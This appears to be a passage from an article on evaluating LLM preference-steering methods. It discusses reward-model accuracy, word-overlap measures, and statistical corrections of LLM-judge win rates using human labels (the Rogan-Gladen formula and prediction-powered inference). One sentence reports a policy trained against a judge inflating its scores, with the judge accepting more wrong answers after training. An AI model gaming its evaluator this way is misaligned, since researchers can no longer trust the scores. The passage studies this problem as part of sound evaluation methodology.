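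Accuracy can still matter. When Malik and colleagues had reward models choose among complete responses, the models with higher benchmark scores generally made better picks. That task is close to what the accuracy test measures. Scoring a half-written title one token at a time is a different task, and a reward model can be good at only one of the two.

PReF was among the methods that did poorly on Pref-LaMP, with a reward-model accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing. But Rezk and colleagues had to change PReF's design to let it score a single unfinished response, so this low accuracy doesn't contradict the result from the 28 volunteers.

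### Is word overlap a better yardstick?

Overlap with a user's own text is also a proxy for how well a model follows that user's preferences. Suppose a researcher's title is "Fast checks for car batteries". The title "Quick tests of vehicle batteries" means the same thing but shares only one of its five words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 20. "Fast cars for battery checks" is about something else, but it shares three words and scores 60.

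BERTScore should handle this example better, and its results in the table are much the same. But a broader form of the objection still applies, because people don't only like what they would have written themselves. A researcher might see a model's title and wish they had thought of it, but both measures would give it a lower score for differing from the researcher's own. Both may also favour the method that puts the user's earlier titles in the prompt, because the model can copy phrases from them.

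The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract. A reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without using any information about the user. That would explain how a single reward model for all users reached 85%. The 20-point gap may therefore reflect topic matching more than individual users' preferences.

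The study shows that a large gain in reward-model accuracy can leave the output's scores almost unchanged on two outside measures, which the methods did not optimize. It doesn't establish that users would find the two sets of titles equally good. Overlap is useful because its errors are probably different from the reward models' errors. A word count can serve the same purpose for a stated preference such as "be concise". For "be uplifting", a text the user once wrote would be a poor target, so it would be better to ask the user to choose between two answers.

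### Correcting a win rate with human labels

People can't judge every response, but researchers can use a small sample of human choices to correct a judge's win rate. They can also model the judge's known biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, fits a statistical model with separate terms for position, length, self-preference and how severe each judge is. Unlike modelling biases, using a human-labelled sample doesn't require researchers to know why the judge makes mistakes, only how often.

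Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here a "true win" is a comparison in which people prefer the method's answer. If θ is the true win rate, the judge recognises a share q₁ of true wins and a share q₀ of true losses. Its wins then come partly from true wins it recognised and partly from losses it got wrong:

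p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judged win rate p is 62%, and a labelled sample shows that the judge recognises 90% of true wins but only 60% of true losses. The corrected rate is

(0.62 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.50 = 44%

Out of 1,000 comparisons, suppose the method truly wins 440 and loses 560. The judge correctly counts 396 of the wins but also counts 224 of the losses as wins, for a total of 620. The method therefore appears to beat the baseline comfortably, even though people prefer the baseline.

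With these values of q₁ and q₀, the judged rate is too high if the true rate is below 80% and too low if it is above 80%, so the judge's errors can also make a very good method look worse than it is.

The correction adds uncertainty, because q₁ and q₀ are themselves estimates. Without some small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues include, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

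where n is the number of judged comparisons, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true wins and true losses in the labelled sample. With 548 judged comparisons and 100 labels of each kind, the margin is about 14 points either way. The corrected rate of 44% could easily be 50% or a little more. Much of this uncertainty comes from dividing by 0.50, which doubles every error. If q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge's verdicts barely depend on the truth, and the corrected rate becomes almost useless.

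Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two similar methods.

(The formula is for verdicts without ties. With ties, researchers need the judge's error rates for all three outcomes, which takes more labels.)

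### Combining the judge with human labels

Someone with 200 human labels could instead report how often people chose the method. In the example above, the margin would be about 6.9 points, roughly half that of the corrected rate. The corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge is quite accurate. Under the formula that Lee and colleagues derive, if q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when the true win rate is 50% and there is no limit on judged comparisons. None of the seven judges they measured on Chatbot Arena pairs was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

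Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently. It starts with the judged win rate and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled comparisons:

estimate = judge's win rate on all comparisons + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge gives the method a 62% win rate overall. On the sample that people also labelled, the judge's rate is 63% and the human rate is 45%. The human rate is 18 points lower, so the estimated overall human win rate is 62 − 18 = 44%.

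If the judge is poor, the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a version that takes a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain human win rate. The weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and with the best weight the result is never less precise than using human labels alone.

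This table compares the methods for the judge in the example, with 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judged comparisons.

| Method | 95% margin | What the labelled sample must share with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | The true win rate |
| Correction with q₁ and q₀ | ±11.9 points | The judge's error rates on true wins and true losses |
| PPI | ±6.7 points | The average gap between judge and people |
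| PPI with the best weight | ±5.9 points | Both the true win rate and the average gap |

The correction with q₁ and q₀ is the least precise, but it stays accurate when the true win rate differs between the labelled sample and the full set. If the labelled questions unusually favoured the method, so that it won 60% of them, the judge would overstate its win rate on them by only 10 points instead of 18. PPI would then give 62 − 10 = 52%, while the correction with q₁ and q₀ would still give 44%. This problem doesn't arise if researchers draw the labelled sample at random from the comparisons they want to correct, and the weighted version of PPI is then the better choice.

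### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight and unlimited judged comparisons, PPI makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The judge in the example has a ρ of 0.51, so 200 labels are worth about 271. That saves 71 human judgments, which is useful but doesn't come close to replacing people. To make each label worth ten, the judge would need a correlation of about 0.95.

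Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, they rarely found larger savings, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

It's unclear how this limit applies to a preference such as "be creative", because recognising a creative answer and writing one are different skills. A strong judge might find a small policy's creative answers easy to assess. But the formula with ρ applies to any preference, and researchers can estimate ρ from the labelled sample they already have.

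Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement with people isn't enough. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, all of its errors could favour the same side, making its win rate up to 15 points too high or too low. Because the win rate could be 15 points too high for one system and 15 points too low for another, the judge's ranking is certain to be right, without further information, only if the true win rates differ by more than 30 points. Real judges are unlikely to be that bad, but few papers on steering methods report differences that large.

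### Why the sample must come from the systems compared

It would be convenient to measure a judge's error rates once, on a public dataset, and use them for every later study. The trouble is that the rates depend on the answers. If a judge likes ornate writing, it will miss more of the losses of a method that writes ornately. In the example, a modest change in the share of true losses that the judge recognises is enough to reverse the conclusion:

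| True losses recognised | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 53% |

A researcher who used the 70% figure from another dataset would report that the method beats the baseline. But if the real figure for this method were 50%, people would prefer the baseline 70% of the time.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can fail if response length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge differently in the labelled sample than elsewhere. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also offers a version of its method that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs. Both approaches need enough human labels in every group and work only if researchers know which groups matter.

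The labels should also come from comparisons that used the same stated preference. A judge may recognise 95% of losses for "be concise", where the longer answer is easy to spot, but far fewer for "be uplifting". Error rates estimated from both sets of labels together would be inaccurate for each preference.

Labels collected before a policy is trained against a judge can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate after training. In Zhou's maths experiment, the training judge accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. A correction based on its original error rate would have left most of the score inflation uncorrected.

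Even a small sample of human judgments would be useful. For the Amulet experiments, researchers could draw 200 random comparisons between Amulet and Linear Alignment for each of the four main preferences, hide which method wrote which answer, and put the answers in random order. At a minute each, the 800 judgments would take about 13 hours. The human labels alone would give each win rate a margin of about seven points, and adding GPT-4o's existing verdicts would make it somewhat smaller. That is precise enough to tell whether a judged win rate of 62% should have been 44%, but not whether it should have been 58%.
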